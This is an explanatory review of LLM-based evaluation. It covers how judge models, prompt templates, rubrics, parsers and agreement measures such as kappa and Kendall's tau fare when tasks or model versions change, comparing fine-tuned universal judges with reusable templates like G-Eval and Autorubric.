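# Reusable templates and universal judges: keeping LLM-based evaluation valid across tasks and model versions

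## Judge models, judging templates and what it means for them to transfer

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that grades the output of other language models. It receives a question, one or more answers and some instructions, and it returns a score, a pass or fail, or a choice between two answers. Researchers use these results to rank models on benchmarks, and developers use them as a reward signal in training. Once a judge works on one task, the practical question is how much of its setup people can reuse when the task, the judge model or the models being graded change.

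Researchers turned to language models as graders because the alternatives were poor. A program can check a multiple-choice answer but not a summary or advice. Human raters can judge these, but they are slow and expensive. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words that an output shares with a reference text, which someone has to write for each new task, and the counts match human ratings poorly. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) compared metrics with human ratings on a collection of news summaries. On a scale where 1 means the same ordering as the human raters and 0 means no relation, three versions of ROUGE averaged between 0.165 and 0.205, while GPT-4, given a prompt that described the quality to be rated, reached 0.514. GPT-4 only narrowly beat the best earlier evaluator, a smaller model trained for the task (0.474), but it needed no such training.

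The other early landmark is MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from writing to mathematics. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had six models answer the questions and collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on which of two answers was better. On first-turn answers, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time, while the voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, these figures fell to 66% and 63% respectively, compared with 33% for random guessing. Agreement was also higher when the two models were further apart, rising from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for lopsided pairs.

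MT-Bench used the field's two dominant judging formats. In pairwise judging, the judge picks the better of two outputs or, in some versions, declares a tie. In pointwise judging, it scores one output on a scale. Comparing every pair of twenty models takes 190 judgments per question, while scoring each model's answer takes only twenty. But pointwise judging can miss small differences. Zheng and colleagues also expected absolute scores to fluctuate more than pairwise results if the judge model changed, though they did not test this.

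### The parts of a judging setup

A judge's verdict depends only partly on its model, although people often name the judge by its model, as in "GPT-4 as judge". In *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) define the practice as a language model's output on an input combined with a context, which is usually a prompt template. A template has a fixed structure with slots. In one they reprint for news summaries, the slots hold the article, the summary and the names of four qualities, and the model rates each quality from 1 to 5. Other common scales run from 1 to 3, 1 to 10 or 0 to 100.

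A full judging setup has seven parts. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) is a good example because it documents nearly all of them. The benchmark tests whether a model can turn a packet of documents about a fictional crisis into a military planning brief.

| Part | What it fixes | In MA-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model | Which model reads and grades | GPT-5.6 |
| Template | The structure of the prompt and its slots | One prompt for all scenarios, with slots for the brief and the rubric but not for the source documents |
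| Rubric | The written criteria | 74 to 170 expert-written requirements per scenario |
| Scale | The possible verdicts | Pass or fail on each requirement, no partial credit |
| Decoding settings | How the model generates its reply, such as randomness or reasoning effort | High reasoning effort |
| Parser | How software turns the reply into data | The reply lists failed requirements only; every unlisted one counts as a pass |
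| Aggregation rule | How single verdicts become a score | Weights from 2 to 9 by importance, with deductions for listed mistakes |

The seemingly minor implementation details in the last rows can change a score. MA-Bench's parser would pass requirements that the judge model had never assessed if the model ended its list early. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) report a worse case from their own work. They had pairs of judges debate their verdicts, and accuracy rose by as much as 0.317 between the first round and the final verdict. But their code had counted every unreadable first-round reply as a vote for answer A and kept no record of how often this happened, so they could not say how much of the gain came from the debate.

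A little notation makes the dependence explicit. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, write a judge as

M(p, x) = J(p, x; r)

where p is the prompt that a user gave, x is the response to be graded, J is the judge model and r is the rubric. With J fixed, two rubrics give two different functions M, and so two different evaluators. Their example is a shop's chatbot. A rubric that asks only for helpful, factual and clear answers may lead the judge to reward a fluent reply that invents a 60-day return window when the policy allows 30 days. Add a line requiring every deadline to match the policy, and the same model may fail the same reply. The remaining parts fit into the notation as well:

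S(p, x) = a(h(J_d(T(p, x; r, k))))

The template T combines the prompt, the response, the rubric r and the scale k into one text. The judge model J generates a reply to that text under decoding settings d, the parser h extracts a verdict from the reply, and the aggregation rule a combines verdicts across criteria or repeated calls. A pairwise judge takes two responses instead of one. Replacing any symbol on the right makes S a different evaluator. The new evaluator may still agree with the old one on nearly every item, but that agreement has to be measured.

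Three biases recur in this literature, and all of them let something other than quality into S:

- Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer for its place in the prompt; one 2026 judge model that Yang and colleagues tested still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when they swapped the two answers.
- Verbosity bias is a tendency to favour longer answers even when the extra length adds nothing.
- Self-preference bias is a tendency to favour outputs from the judge model itself or its relatives.

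### What a setup may have to survive

A new task or domain is the most visible change. For example, a team with a working judge for news summaries might want one for medical advice. The questions change, and usually the criteria do too.

The judge can also change. A judge change is any change in the judge model or its prompt, announced or not. For example, a provider may retire the old model, or a team may move to a cheaper one.

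In a stream change, the judge, task and rubric stay the same, but the answers come from newer models with different habits and fewer obvious errors. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this case from the arrival of new questions. It treats a pairwise judge's input as drawn from a distribution of questions and a distribution of responses, either of which can shift while the other stays fixed. A judge could handle unfamiliar questions and still misgrade a stronger model's answers.

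In practice the changes arrive together and quickly. When Gemini 4 Neon came out on 18 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) counted it as Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks. Constantin's *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (2026) reports that Neon replaced Gemini 4 Argon in the Gemini app. That is a stream change for anyone who grades the app's answers, and also a judge change for anyone who adopts Neon as a grader. If a score moves after both changes, it is impossible to tell from the score alone which was responsible. Yang and colleagues use the term "evaluator-replacement ambiguity" for a narrower version of the problem, in which only the judge has changed and it is still unclear whether the new one is more capable, differently biased or just parsed differently.

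Providers do not announce every change to a model. Many teams pin a model by requesting one dated version by name. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) warns that pinning cannot rule out an unannounced change unless the provider also returns a fingerprint, an identifier for the configuration that produced the reply.

The obvious safeguard is validation: measuring a setup's agreement with human labels on the task where people will use it. Validation takes expert time. MT-Bench needed 58 voters, and for MA-Bench, four credentialed military planners each graded the same 190 verdicts. Few teams could repeat that every two weeks, which is why transfer is of interest. A setup, or part of one, transfers to new conditions if its agreement with human labels there stays close to the agreement found during validation under the old conditions. How close it must stay depends on the measure.

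### Measures of agreement

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the human label. If people and a judge each pick the better answer in ten pairs and make the same choice in eight, accuracy is 80%. Accuracy is easy to understand, but a judge can score well by always giving the most common verdict.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), where chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each kept their own proportion of passes and fails but assigned them at random. Suppose people pass 90 of 100 answers. For a judge that passes all 100, accuracy and chance agreement are both 90%, so kappa is 0. Another judge passes 84 of the 90 good answers and fails 6 of the 10 bad ones. Its accuracy is also 90%, but chance agreement is 80.4%, so kappa is 0.49. Lopsided verdicts like these are common. In *Evaluating Agent Skills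 for Version-Specific Plugin Migration* (2026), the main judge gave full credit in 300 of 328 decisions, so a second judge that always gave full credit would have matched it 91.5% of the time.

A judge's kappa with human raters needs to be compared with the raters' kappa with one another. The MA-Bench judge averaged a kappa of 0.40 with each of its four planners, roughly level with the planners' average of 0.43 with one another. The judge matched the planners' majority on 78% of the 164 verdicts that had one, for a kappa of 0.54. This higher kappa does not make the judge better than a planner, because a majority is a steadier target than any one person.

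Kendall's tau measures whether two raters put items in the same order. It is the number of pairs of items that both raters order the same way, minus the number they order oppositely, divided by the total number of pairs. If people rank four answers A, B, C, D and the judge ranks them A, C, B, D, five of the six pairs agree and one disagrees, so tau is 4/6, or 0.67. Spearman's correlation, which many papers report instead, uses the difference between each item's two ranks and gives 0.8 for the same example. Both measures run from −1 to 1, but their values are not directly comparable.

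Some versions of the tau formula shrink the denominator when scores tie, which can raise tau for a judge that gives hard cases the same score. Liu and colleagues attributed a higher tau to ties when they compared whole-number scores with fine-grained ones from the same GPT-4 judge. The whole-number scores had the higher tau (0.446 against 0.418) but the lower Spearman correlation (0.502 against 0.514).

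Mean absolute error is the average gap between two sets of scores, ignoring sign. If people give three answers 4, 3 and 5 and the judge gives them 5, 3 and 3, the gaps are 1, 0 and 2, so the error is 1 point. The measure can also compare two judges. *Scoring What Matters* reports a mean gap of 0.339 points on a ten-point scale between two judge models over 499 inputs, with a Spearman correlation of 0.937, and notes that this agreement does not validate either judge against human preference.

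These measures can give conflicting results for the same judge. Suppose a team's current judge gives five outputs exactly the scores people gave them, and the team is considering two replacements.

| Output | Current judge (same as human scores) | Replacement A | Replacement B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Average | 5.2 | 7.2 | 5.2 |
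| Kendall's tau with human scores | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Mean absolute error | 0 | 2.0 | 0.8 |

Replacement A ranks the outputs exactly as the current judge does, but its average is two points higher. Replacement B has the same average as the current judge and a smaller error than A, but it puts the wrong output first. A is therefore the better substitute for a team that wants to pick the best output. B is better for a team that ships everything scoring 6 or more, because it passes only outputs 1 and 2, as people would, while A also passes 3 and 4. Subtracting two points from each of A's scores corrects them completely, but no adjustment to B's scores that keeps higher scores higher can put outputs 1 and 2 in the right order.

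Real judges show the first pattern, at least approximately. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues regraded their briefs with judge models from two other companies. Both passed items more readily than the original judge, by a roughly constant amount, and the three judges' rankings of ten models had Spearman correlations of 0.89 to 0.94. The judges agreed less on single requirements, with kappas of 0.61 to 0.70. The two substitutes' kappas with the planners' majority were 0.43 and 0.34, compared with 0.54 for the original judge. So judges can rank models almost identically and still differ a good deal on individual verdicts, probably because many errors cancel in an average over thousands of verdicts. The comparison with the planners favours the original judge, since the benchmark's builders had chosen the prompt for its agreement with those same planners. Other replacements reorder items or give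 nearly all of them the same score, and *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) treats these as separate failures with separate remedies.

### Three views of what can be reused

One view is that a sufficiently capable judge model can be universal, grading any task under any criteria without validation on that task. Another is that the reusable part is the template, a prompt structure that stays fixed while people fill in the task, the criteria and the output to be graded. A third is that neither transfers safely, and each task needs its own criteria and its own check against human labels before anyone relies on the scores.

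## The case for one judge for every task

The first argument for a universal judge is that it would reduce the work of validation. A team that grades summaries, code and customer emails with three separate setups has to check each one against human labels, and check it again whenever a part changes. With one judge for every task, people could pool that effort and validate a single model thoroughly. Scores would also be easier to compare, because a difference between two tasks' scores could not come from using different graders. Any improvement to the judge would apply to every task at once.

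There is also reason to expect a single judge to work, because models trained on a wide mix of tasks can often follow instructions for tasks they have never seen. Vu, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Autoraters*, reasoned that a model trained on enough varied human judgments should likewise learn general patterns in how people judge. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, add that a judge that handles only one format is soon inadequate, because developers now use judges to compare answers, find errors in single steps of a solution and supply rewards in training, in domains from mathematics to tool use.

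### Two kinds of universal judge

One kind of universal judge is a fine-tuned judge, an existing model that developers train further on many judging tasks. *Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual reasons for building one: anyone can inspect an open model, control it and run it cheaply, while a commercial model's training data is secret.

The other kind is a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general models available, with one general prompt. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) has a typical example. The model is instructed to act as an impartial judge, to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, to ignore length, and to answer yes or no. The same prompt is used for every task that needs a judge. It allows for extra criteria, but a team that writes those for each task is close to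 using a template.

The two kinds need separate evidence, because fine-tuning can take away some of the flexibility that makes a prompted model attractive.

### How developers train a generalist judge

The fine-tuned judges of 2023 mostly learned one format, pointwise or pairwise. Prometheus 2 was an early attempt to combine them. Kim and colleagues began with 100,000 pointwise examples covering 1,000 written criteria, then paired up the scored answers to make 200,000 pairwise examples. They trained one model on each set and merged the two by averaging their weights, the numbers that a model learns in training:

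merged weights = α × pointwise weights + (1 − α) × pairwise weights

The final models used a refinement of this formula. For the smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, training on both sets together led to worse pointwise scoring than either merging or pointwise training alone. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, with 1 as a perfect fit. The smaller model's average correlation with GPT-4's scores was 0.539 after pointwise training alone, 0.485 after joint training and 0.624 after merging. On one benchmark, the larger Prometheus 2 model had a correlation of 0.555 with human scores, compared with 0.679 for GPT-4.

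The best way to mix formats is still unsettled. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) conjectures that joint training beats merging at every value of α if the pairs are built from the pointwise items. But Kim and colleagues had also built their pairs from pointwise items, and found that merging worked better.

FLAMe, the judge that Vu and colleagues built at Google, relied on varied training data instead. They collected 5.3 million human judgments from earlier research and sorted them into 102 tasks, spending three to four hours on each dataset to work out what the original raters had been asked. They then converted every task to one text format with instructions, context and the expected verdict. In one example, the context is a news article and a summary, and the summary fails because the article never mentions a "concrete plinth". They trained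 a 24B model on this mixture for 30,000 steps.

Vu and colleagues report that FLAMe beat every commercial model they tested on 8 of 12 benchmarks, 11 of which were not used in its main training. That count takes the best of three FLAMe variants on each benchmark, so it may overstate how well a single general judge performs. The basic model led on five benchmarks, including the one it had trained on. On RewardBench, a popular set of answer pairs, it scored 86.0% to GPT-4's 85.9%. Most of the individual tasks used 256 examples, so differences of a few points on them could be due to chance.

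Specialising a judge can also make it worse at other tasks. Fifty more training steps on four pairwise datasets raised FLAMe's RewardBench score to 87.8%, but its accuracy at choosing between continuations of a text fell from 69.9% to 57.5%.

### CompassJudger-2

*CompassJudger-2* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent recipe from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It starts from two general models, Qwen2.5 7B and 32B, and has five steps.

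1. **Repair old judgments.** Outdated models had written many of the judgments in public datasets. For data from before October 2024, a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, wrote new judgments, and the team kept those that matched the human label. In newer data they swapped in prompt templates from several benchmarks to vary the wording.
2. **Add reasoning to bare labels.** Many preference datasets record which answer won but not why. The larger model wrote several judgments for each item, and the team threw out those with the wrong verdict. This is called rejection sampling. The reasoning prompt asks for the user's demand, the strengths and weaknesses of each answer, and then a choice.
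3. **Create new judging data.** Some of it grades answers to knowledge and mathematics questions with known solutions. The rest compares chat answers in contrasting styles, under an instruction that says which style to prefer.
4. **Mix in ordinary instructions.** These preserve the model's general abilities. Leaving them out made little difference to its judging.
5. **Train on the result, with extra weight on the verdict.** The model learns to reproduce the accepted judgments, and a separate term in the training objective rewards the right choice.

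The last step uses what the field calls a verifiable reward:

r(x, y) = 1 if the verdict in judgment y on item x matches the label, and 0 otherwise

"Verifiable" means only that software can check the match. If the label is wrong, the judge learns the error. In full reinforcement learning, the judge would write new judgments throughout training and collect this reward on each. CompassJudger-2 approximates that with the stored correct judgments and adds a penalty at the position of the verdict:

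loss = max(0, γ − log P(right verdict) + log P(wrong verdict))

Zhang and colleagues set γ to 10. If the judge gives the right verdict a probability of 90% and the wrong one 10%, the logarithms of the two probabilities differ by about 2.2, which leaves a loss of 7.8. The loss reaches zero only when the right verdict is about 22,000 times as probable as the wrong one, so training pushes the judge towards certainty even on debatable items. The penalty raised the 7B model's average over four benchmarks from 69.90 to 72.11, and about two-thirds of the gain came from one benchmark, RMB.

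By 2026, full reinforcement learning on this kind of reward had become the dominant method, according to *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026). The paper points out that the reward gives every word of a judgment the same credit, so nothing directly teaches the judge to choose and weigh criteria well. A judge can earn full reward for reaching the right verdict for bad reasons, and those reasons may fail on a new task.

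These are the main CompassJudger-2 results, next to the general models it started from, its predecessor and a much larger general model:

| Judge model | JudgerBenchV2 | JudgeBench | RMB | RewardBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.14 | 23.23 | 69.03 | 79.69 | 57.27 |
| CompassJudger-2 7B | 60.52 | 63.06 | 73.90 | 90.96 | 72.11 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 62.97 | 59.84 | 74.99 | 85.61 | 70.85 |
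| CompassJudger-1 32B | 60.33 | 62.29 | 77.63 | 86.17 | 71.61 |
| CompassJudger-2 32B | 62.21 | 65.48 | 72.98 | 92.62 | 73.32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 61.40 | 65.97 | 75.59 | 84.68 | 71.91 |

The gains are large for the small model, which matches a general model more than thirty times its size. Training raised the 32B model's average by only 2.5 points and lowered its score on two of the four benchmarks. Similarly, CompassJudger-2 at 32B has a higher average than CompassJudger-1 at the same size but scores 4.65 points lower on RMB. These drops weaken the idea that a judge that is better on average is better on every benchmark.

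The benchmarks have limits too. Zhang and colleagues built JudgerBenchV2 themselves and used the majority verdicts of three other language models as its labels, so a high score measures agreement with those models rather than with people. They also say that many judge models have overfitted to RewardBench, where their own judge scores highest.

### The main objection: fine-tuned judges fail outside their format

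A fine-tuned judge may look general only because its test data resembles its training data. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* by running four fine-tuned judges from 2023 on one another's test sets, changing the prompts as little as possible. Three of the test sets are pairwise, and the fourth, from the first version of Prometheus, is pointwise.

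| Judge model | Format in training | JudgeLM test (accuracy, %) | PandaLM test (accuracy, %) | Auto-J test (agreement, %) | Prometheus test (Pearson) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | Pairwise | 82.39 | 68.17 | 45.3 | 0.398 |
| PandaLM 7B | Pairwise | 66.44 | 68.97 | 40.0 | 0.417 |
| Auto-J 13B | Both | 77.79 | 72.17 | 53.6 | 0.614 |
| Prometheus 13B | Pointwise | 24.58 | 29.03 | 16.2 | 0.864 |
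| Prometheus 13B, scoring each answer separately | Pointwise | 54.24 | 45.25 | 47.8 | – |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | – | 72.57 | 64.36 | 42.7 | 0.636 |
| GPT-4, prompted | – | 84.24 | 75.78 | 56.9 | 0.742 |

Prometheus had the best score of all on its own test and the worst on the other three, partly because those three used a pairwise format. When Huang and colleagues had it score each answer separately and compared the scores, its results improved a great deal, though it still trailed every other judge on two of the three tests. The two purely pairwise judges did poorly on the pointwise test, with correlations of about 0.4.

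The prompted GPT models did not collapse in this way. GPT-4 scored highest on all three pairwise tests and second to Prometheus on the pointwise one. Its lead should be discounted somewhat because GPT-4 supplied the labels for the JudgeLM and Prometheus tests, but it also led on the two tests with human labels. GPT-3.5 was consistent but not especially good, and all three judges with pairwise training beat it on the PandaLM test.

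Huang and colleagues think fine-tuning on a single task turns a language model into a "task-specific classifier". To test this, they trained DeBERTa on the same data. DeBERTa is a much smaller model of an older type that can assign labels but cannot write text. On the JudgeLM test it scored 81.30%, close to the 82.44% of a 7B language model with the same training. On the Prometheus test, the small and large models' scores correlated at 0.954 with each other but at only about 0.63 with GPT-4's. So the fine-tuned judges seem to have learned the dataset, with little benefit from the larger model's language ability.

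Two of the judges also seemed to ignore their instructions. Auto-J was right 58.3% of the time when asked to check specifically for factual errors in answers to questions, and 59.6% of the time with its ordinary prompt. A judge that does not respond to its rubric cannot apply whatever criteria it is given, even if it scores well on a familiar test. Huang and colleagues still concluded, in the version they published at the ACL conference in 2025, that a fine-tuned judge is no general substitute for GPT-4.

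### The reply: train on mixed formats

Defenders of fine-tuned judges can answer that Huang and colleagues tested specialists, and the table partly supports them. Auto-J, the one judge trained in both formats, was the only fine-tuned model that did reasonably well on all four tests, and it beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own test. It was also larger than the two pairwise judges, so the mixed training may not fully explain its results.

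Xu and colleagues at Salesforce took this reply further with their FARE judges, which they trained on 2.5 million examples in five formats: comparing two answers, finding faulty steps, checking an answer against a reference solution, checking an answer without one, and giving a single rating. They used a form of rejection sampling in which the model learned from its own correct judgments rather than from a larger model. The table compares FARE-20B with the general model it started from and with GPT-5.

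| Benchmark and format | gpt-oss-20B, prompted | FARE-20B | GPT-5, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench (pairwise, reasoning) | 59.4 | 64.3 | 84.9 |
| When2Call (pairwise, tool use) | 61.3 | 76.7 | 75.8 |
| ProcessBench (finding faulty steps) | 73.9 | 84.4 | 84.6 |
| VerifyBench-Hard (checking with a reference) | 83.6 | 85.1 | 90.5 |

FARE-20B improved on its starting model in every row, so one model can judge in several formats without the collapse that Huang and colleagues saw. It still trailed GPT-5 by 20 points on JudgeBench, where guessing scores 25% because the judge has to pick the right answer in both orders. The main benchmarks also leave out single ratings, the format in which the pairwise judges had failed. Training on a further 15,000 coding examples raised FARE-20B's accuracy on one coding task by about 10 points, so even this broad judge gained from specialising.

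The evidence from the other generalist judges is narrower. All four benchmarks in the CompassJudger-2 paper test whether a judge can pick the better answer, so they don't measure pointwise scoring. Zhang and colleagues also tested a changed prompt by adding a sentence saying that users prefer more detail when both answers are correct. The score of a rival judge, RISE-32B, fell by 10.67 points on the hardest chat questions, while CompassJudger-2's score changed less. The smaller change could mean that CompassJudger-2 applied the sentence only to correct answers, or that it ignored the sentence, which is how Auto-J behaved in the earlier tests.

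*Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) comes closer to the test that the objection calls for. It trained one judge on several evaluation tasks involving images and text, and reports that the judge generalised well to pairwise formats absent from its training. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), however, supports the objection. It picked Prometheus 2 as the most flexible specialised judge but still concluded that most such models are too limited for general use. Kim and colleagues had conceded much the same. Prometheus 2 can score from 1 to 5 or choose between two answers, but a team that wants a ten-point scale or a checklist needs something else. New questions are a problem too, since Singh and colleagues found that nearly all the fine-tuned judges they tested lost accuracy on questions absent from training.

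The objection therefore doesn't hold for formats included in the training mixture. There is little evidence on other formats, and for those a prompted frontier model looks like the better candidate for a universal judge.

### How many prompted models judge as people do

Han, Titericz and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) tested this second kind of judge in *Judge's Verdict*. They gave 54 language models, 43 open and 11 closed, the same task as human experts, which was to compare an answer with a reference answer and decide whether it was right, partly right or wrong. Three experts graded each of the 1,994 answers, which came from six datasets. The experts' average kappa with one another was 0.801.

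The first test required a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average score, and 36 models passed. But a judge can correlate almost perfectly with people and still be consistently too harsh or too lenient, like Replacement A in the earlier example.

The second hurdle therefore used kappa. Han and colleagues put each model in a group with the three experts and calculated

z = (model's average kappa − human average kappa) / standard deviation of the human kappas

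Twenty-three models had z between −1 and 1 and counted as human-like, because their agreement with the group fell within the normal human range. Another four had z above 1, meaning that they agreed with the experts more than the experts typically agreed with one another. Han and colleagues call these models "super-consistent." They may have made fewer mistakes, or they may have missed subtleties on which experts reasonably differ, but the study cannot distinguish between these explanations. So 27 of the 54 models passed both tests, while nine passed on correlation but failed on kappa. GPT-4o was one of the nine, with a correlation of 0.818 and a kappa of 0.728.

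The number of models that pass depends on the limit. Eighteen would pass with a limit of 0.5 instead of 1, and 33 would pass with a limit of 1.96. Models near the limit differ very little, and because the human baseline changes with each group, a model with a kappa of 0.753 passed while one with 0.754 failed.

This result partly supports using a universal judge, since half of a broad selection of models, none of them among the specialised judges above, graded about as consistently as trained experts. But they were tested on a single, well-defined task with a reference answer, and the best judge for one task may not be the best for another. GPT-5-chat also did worse than two older models. Its kappa was 0.720, compared with 0.806 for GPT-4.5 and 0.792 for GPT-4.1, and it failed the human-likeness test that both of them passed, so a team that had validated GPT-4.5 on this task and then upgraded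 to GPT-5-chat would have ended up with a worse judge.

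## The case for a reusable template filled in for each task

Much of the work of building a judge has little to do with the task. Whether the judge will grade poems or tax advice, someone has to choose a reply format, write the parser, decide what happens to unreadable replies and guard against position bias. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) call redoing this work for every project a "reinvention tax". A reusable template avoids most of it. A team keeps the template T, the scale k, the decoding settings d, the parser h and the aggregation rule a, and changes only the rubric r. The team can also replace the judge model J, since any capable model can read the prompt.

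A reusable template has several advantages over a universal judge. A person who knows the returns policy can write and correct the criteria in plain English, without training a model. If a provider withdraws the judge model, the team still has the template, whereas what a fine-tuned judge has learned about judging exists only in that model's weights. Because everything else stays fixed, a team that edits one criterion can attribute any change in the scores to that edit, apart from random variation.

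A reusable template also carries fixes over to new tasks, so nobody has to rediscover them. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses a prompt to grade responses on one criterion at a time, and the prompt's fixed part contains rules for cases that tend to confuse graders. If a criterion lists examples after "such as", the response doesn't need to contain all of them. If a criterion describes a fault, "met" means that the response has the fault.

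Researchers routinely use the same template with different judge models. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several cognitive skills, sends the same structured request to five judge models from three companies. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) gives two models the same prompt template, in which only the question, the answer and the description of the quality to be rated change. These examples show that a template can run on different models, but not that the models will reach the same verdicts.

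### One template, two tasks

Here is a simple template for checking a response against a document. The parts in braces are slots, and the rest never changes.

```
Check one response against a source document.
Rely only on the source. Ignore length and style.

Request: {request}
Source: {source}
Response: {response}
Criterion: {criterion}

First explain your reasoning in one or two sentences,
citing the source. Then choose one verdict:
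met, not met, or cannot assess.
Reply in JSON with the fields "reason" and "verdict".
```

The table fills it in for two quite different tasks.

| Slot | News summary | Support answer |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Summarise this article in three sentences | Can I return headphones that I bought three weeks ago and opened? |
| Source | The article | The shop's returns policy |
| Response | The summary | The chatbot's reply |
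| First criterion | Every statement in the summary has support in the article | Every deadline and condition in the reply matches the policy |
| Second criterion | None | The reply mentions every exception that applies to the customer's item |

The rest of the setup stays the same. The judge sees one criterion per call, and the software retries an unreadable reply once before recording it as missing. The score is the share of assessable criteria that the response meets.

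If the article says that a company plans to cut 200 jobs and the summary says that it has cut them, the judge should return "not met". In the support task, the shop might accept electronics within 30 days unless the customer has opened them, and the chatbot might reply that customers can return electronics within 30 days. That reply meets the first criterion because the deadline is right, but it fails the second because this customer can't return the headphones. A team that reused only the faithfulness criterion from the summary task would have passed this misleading reply. The template works for both tasks, but whoever fills it in still has to know what a good support answer needs.

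### G-Eval and Google's templates

G-Eval, which Liu and colleagues used to evaluate the news summaries described earlier, is an early version of this idea. It has three steps.

1. A person writes a short description of the task and a definition of one quality, such as coherence.
2. The judge model turns these into a list of evaluation steps, which then become part of the prompt.
3. The judge receives the prompt with the text to be graded and fills in a form with a score.

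The final score is an average over the possible scores, weighted by how probable the judge finds each one:

score = Σ p(s) × s

If the judge gives a 60% probability to 4, 30% to 3 and 10% to 5, the score is the weighted average, 3.8. Liu and colleagues used this weighting because judges that reply with a single number often give the same one, such as 3 out of 5, to many different texts. GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so they estimated them from the frequency of each score in 20 sampled replies. The same procedure worked for chatbot replies after they changed the task description and the qualities to be scored.

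G-Eval leaves the evaluation steps to the model, while commercial libraries usually let people write them. Google Cloud's *Metric prompt templates for model-based evaluation* divides a template into these parts:

| Part | Who supplies it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Google, by default | The judge's role and the general procedure |
| Metric definition | User, optional | The name and meaning of the quality |
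| Criteria | User, required | What the response has to do |
| Rating rubric | User, required | The possible scores and what each one means |
| Examples | User, optional | Graded responses, with 5 to 10 suggested |
| Evaluation steps | User, optional | The order in which to check things |
| Inputs | User, required | Slots for the prompt, the response and any other data |

Ready-made templates cover qualities such as fluency, safety and groundedness (using only information from the prompt). Most come in pointwise and pairwise forms. To adapt one, a user adds the missing criteria and slots for any new data, then rewrites the rating rubric to match. Google's example adds a reference summary and a criterion for agreeing with it.

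The last step is easy to get wrong. In Google's sample rubric for summaries, scores of 5 and 4 have the same description: the summary follows instructions and is grounded, concise and fluent. A score of 3 is for a summary that is neither very concise nor fluent, so a fluent but wordy summary fits none of the levels. The scales also differ between templates. Groundedness is 0 or 1, coherence runs from 1 to 5, and verbosity runs from −2 (too short) to 2 (too long), with 0 as the ideal. A model that alternates between far too short and far too long would average the ideal score. The pairwise templates always put the baseline model's answer first, so users have to control for position bias themselves, for example by running each comparison in both orders.

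Other libraries package more of the setup. Fiddler, which sells evaluation software, lets customers bundle a prompt, its inputs and its output types into one reusable object. Inspect, an open-source toolkit from the UK's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit Meridian Labs, has reusable scorers and more than 200 ready-made evaluations.

### What Autorubric standardises

Autorubric, open-source software that Rao and Callison-Burch released in March 2026, comes closest to holding everything constant except the criteria. It deals with the wordy-summary problem by judging each criterion in a separate call, so no score covers several qualities. A criterion can be a yes-or-no question, ordered levels or unordered categories. The software shuffles the order of the options, requires a written reason for each verdict and lets the judge answer that it can't assess a criterion. Users can also add graded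 examples or have several judge models vote.

It then combines the verdicts in a fixed way:

score = (sum of weight × verdict) / (sum of positive weights), limited to between 0 and 1

Negative weights act as penalties. Suppose a support answer is graded on three criteria with weights of 3, 2 and 1, with a penalty of 2 for promising something the shop doesn't offer. A reply that meets the first and third criteria but incurs the penalty scores (3 + 1 − 2) / 6, or 0.33. If the judge can't assess the second criterion and the software skips it, the same reply scores (3 + 1 − 2) / 4, or 0.50. A template includes defaults like skipping such criteria, and a team that doesn't know about them could easily misread its scores.

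Rao and Callison-Burch tested the framework on three very different tasks. The first was grading students' chemistry answers against 27 yes-or-no criteria. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, accuracy on 819 held-out decisions was 78.0%, and adding five graded examples raised it to 80.7%. Prompting GPT-4 had given 70.9% in earlier work, but Gemini 3 Flash is a much newer model, so the improvement may not be due to the template. The template was still less accurate than a small model trained specifically on this grading task, which had reached 86.8%.

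The second test compared three AI research assistants on 65 research questions with 931 criteria, and it shows the effect of changing only the judge model.

| System | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | Gemini 3 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini DeepResearch | 0.692 | 0.810 |
| OpenAI DeepResearch | 0.620 | 0.771 |
| Grok3 DeepSearch | 0.579 | 0.618 |

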